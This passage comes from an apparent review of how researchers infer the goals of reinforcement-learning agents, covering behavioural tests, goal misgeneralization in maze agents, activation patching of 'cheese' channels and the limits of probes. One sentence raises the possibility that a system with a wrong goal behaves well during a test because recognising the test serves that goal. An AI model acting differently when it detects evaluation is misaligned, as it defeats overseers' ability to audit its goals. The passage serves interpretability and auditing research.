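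More tests rule out some candidate goals but rarely all of them. As Arghal and colleagues recount, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design the agent's surroundings and the agent sees everything, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly. Designers can build a maze that is fully visible to the agent, but a trained network will not maximise utility or generalise perfectly. One proof in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs a model that matches all the observed interactions but leaves open what would happen under other conditions.

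Arghal and colleagues also point out that a system with a wrong goal might behave well during a test because doing so serves that goal. Nothing suggests that a maze-running mouse can do this, but the possibility matters for agents that can recognise a test.

An agent may also behave as if it is pursuing a goal that it does not represent internally. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree that people can read. The agent had to reach a goal square without touching lava. Its tree showed that it had mainly learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall. It looked as if it was heading for the goal only because the wall led there. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They call this goal misgeneralization, but by the competence test that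 Langosco and colleagues used, getting stuck is a capability failure.

### Evidence from inside networks

Most agents are neural networks whose policies nobody can read directly, so researchers look for internal signals that track a possible goal and then change those signals. In the mouse agent that Mini and colleagues studied, one layer about halfway through the network had 128 channels, each a grid of numbers. In eleven of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese.

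The researchers then tested whether the mouse used these channels. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the values of the eleven channels into its run on the first maze, and checked whether the mouse's most likely move changed at the point where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the mouse mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

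Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse to another part of the maze. The researchers measured control with a score based on the probability that the mouse takes each step towards a chosen square. The score averaged 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. Some results are also hard to reconcile with the idea of separate goals that a designer can strengthen or weaken. Subtracting a "cheese" signal made the mouse less likely to seek cheese, but adding the same signal had no effect.

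This kind of intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe, a small program trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity. A probe shows that the information is present, but the agent may not act on it. The mouse's network tracked the cheese even in mazes where the mouse ignored it. A probe can also learn to compute the fact instead of reading it from the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checked for this by comparing probes of a Sokoban agent's internal activity with probes that received only the raw picture of the puzzle. It also used small probes, with 160 or 1,440 parameters, to limit how much they could compute.

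Later results with probes are mixed. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that simple probes could identify the current subgoal in a network trained on recordings of goal-directed behaviour without subgoal labels. Accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% halfway through the network, which is too low to establish what an agent is pursuing at a given moment. Arghal and colleagues used probes on a language-model agent to decode a coarse map of the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map, but it had received its task in a prompt, so the result provides little evidence about goals learned from reward.

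Elliott and colleagues' complexity measure can be used without a list of rival goals. It averaged only 28 while the mouse moved up or left at random, and it rose sharply at each change of stage. In a real audit, a sudden rise between two checkpoints could help designers decide where to test more closely, but it would not identify the goal the agent had adopted. The measure can also change without much change in behaviour. In every run, it fell gradually after the mouse had learned to go to the cheese, while the policy stayed almost the same.

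None of these studies looked inside an agent trained against an adversary. The level-replay mice in the invented audit would make a good first case. If copying the dish's position from another maze redirects them and copying the cheese's position does not, that would support the conclusion that they follow the dish. If neither change has any effect, the researchers may have missed some of the relevant channels, as Mini and colleagues did, so the mice might still be following the dish.
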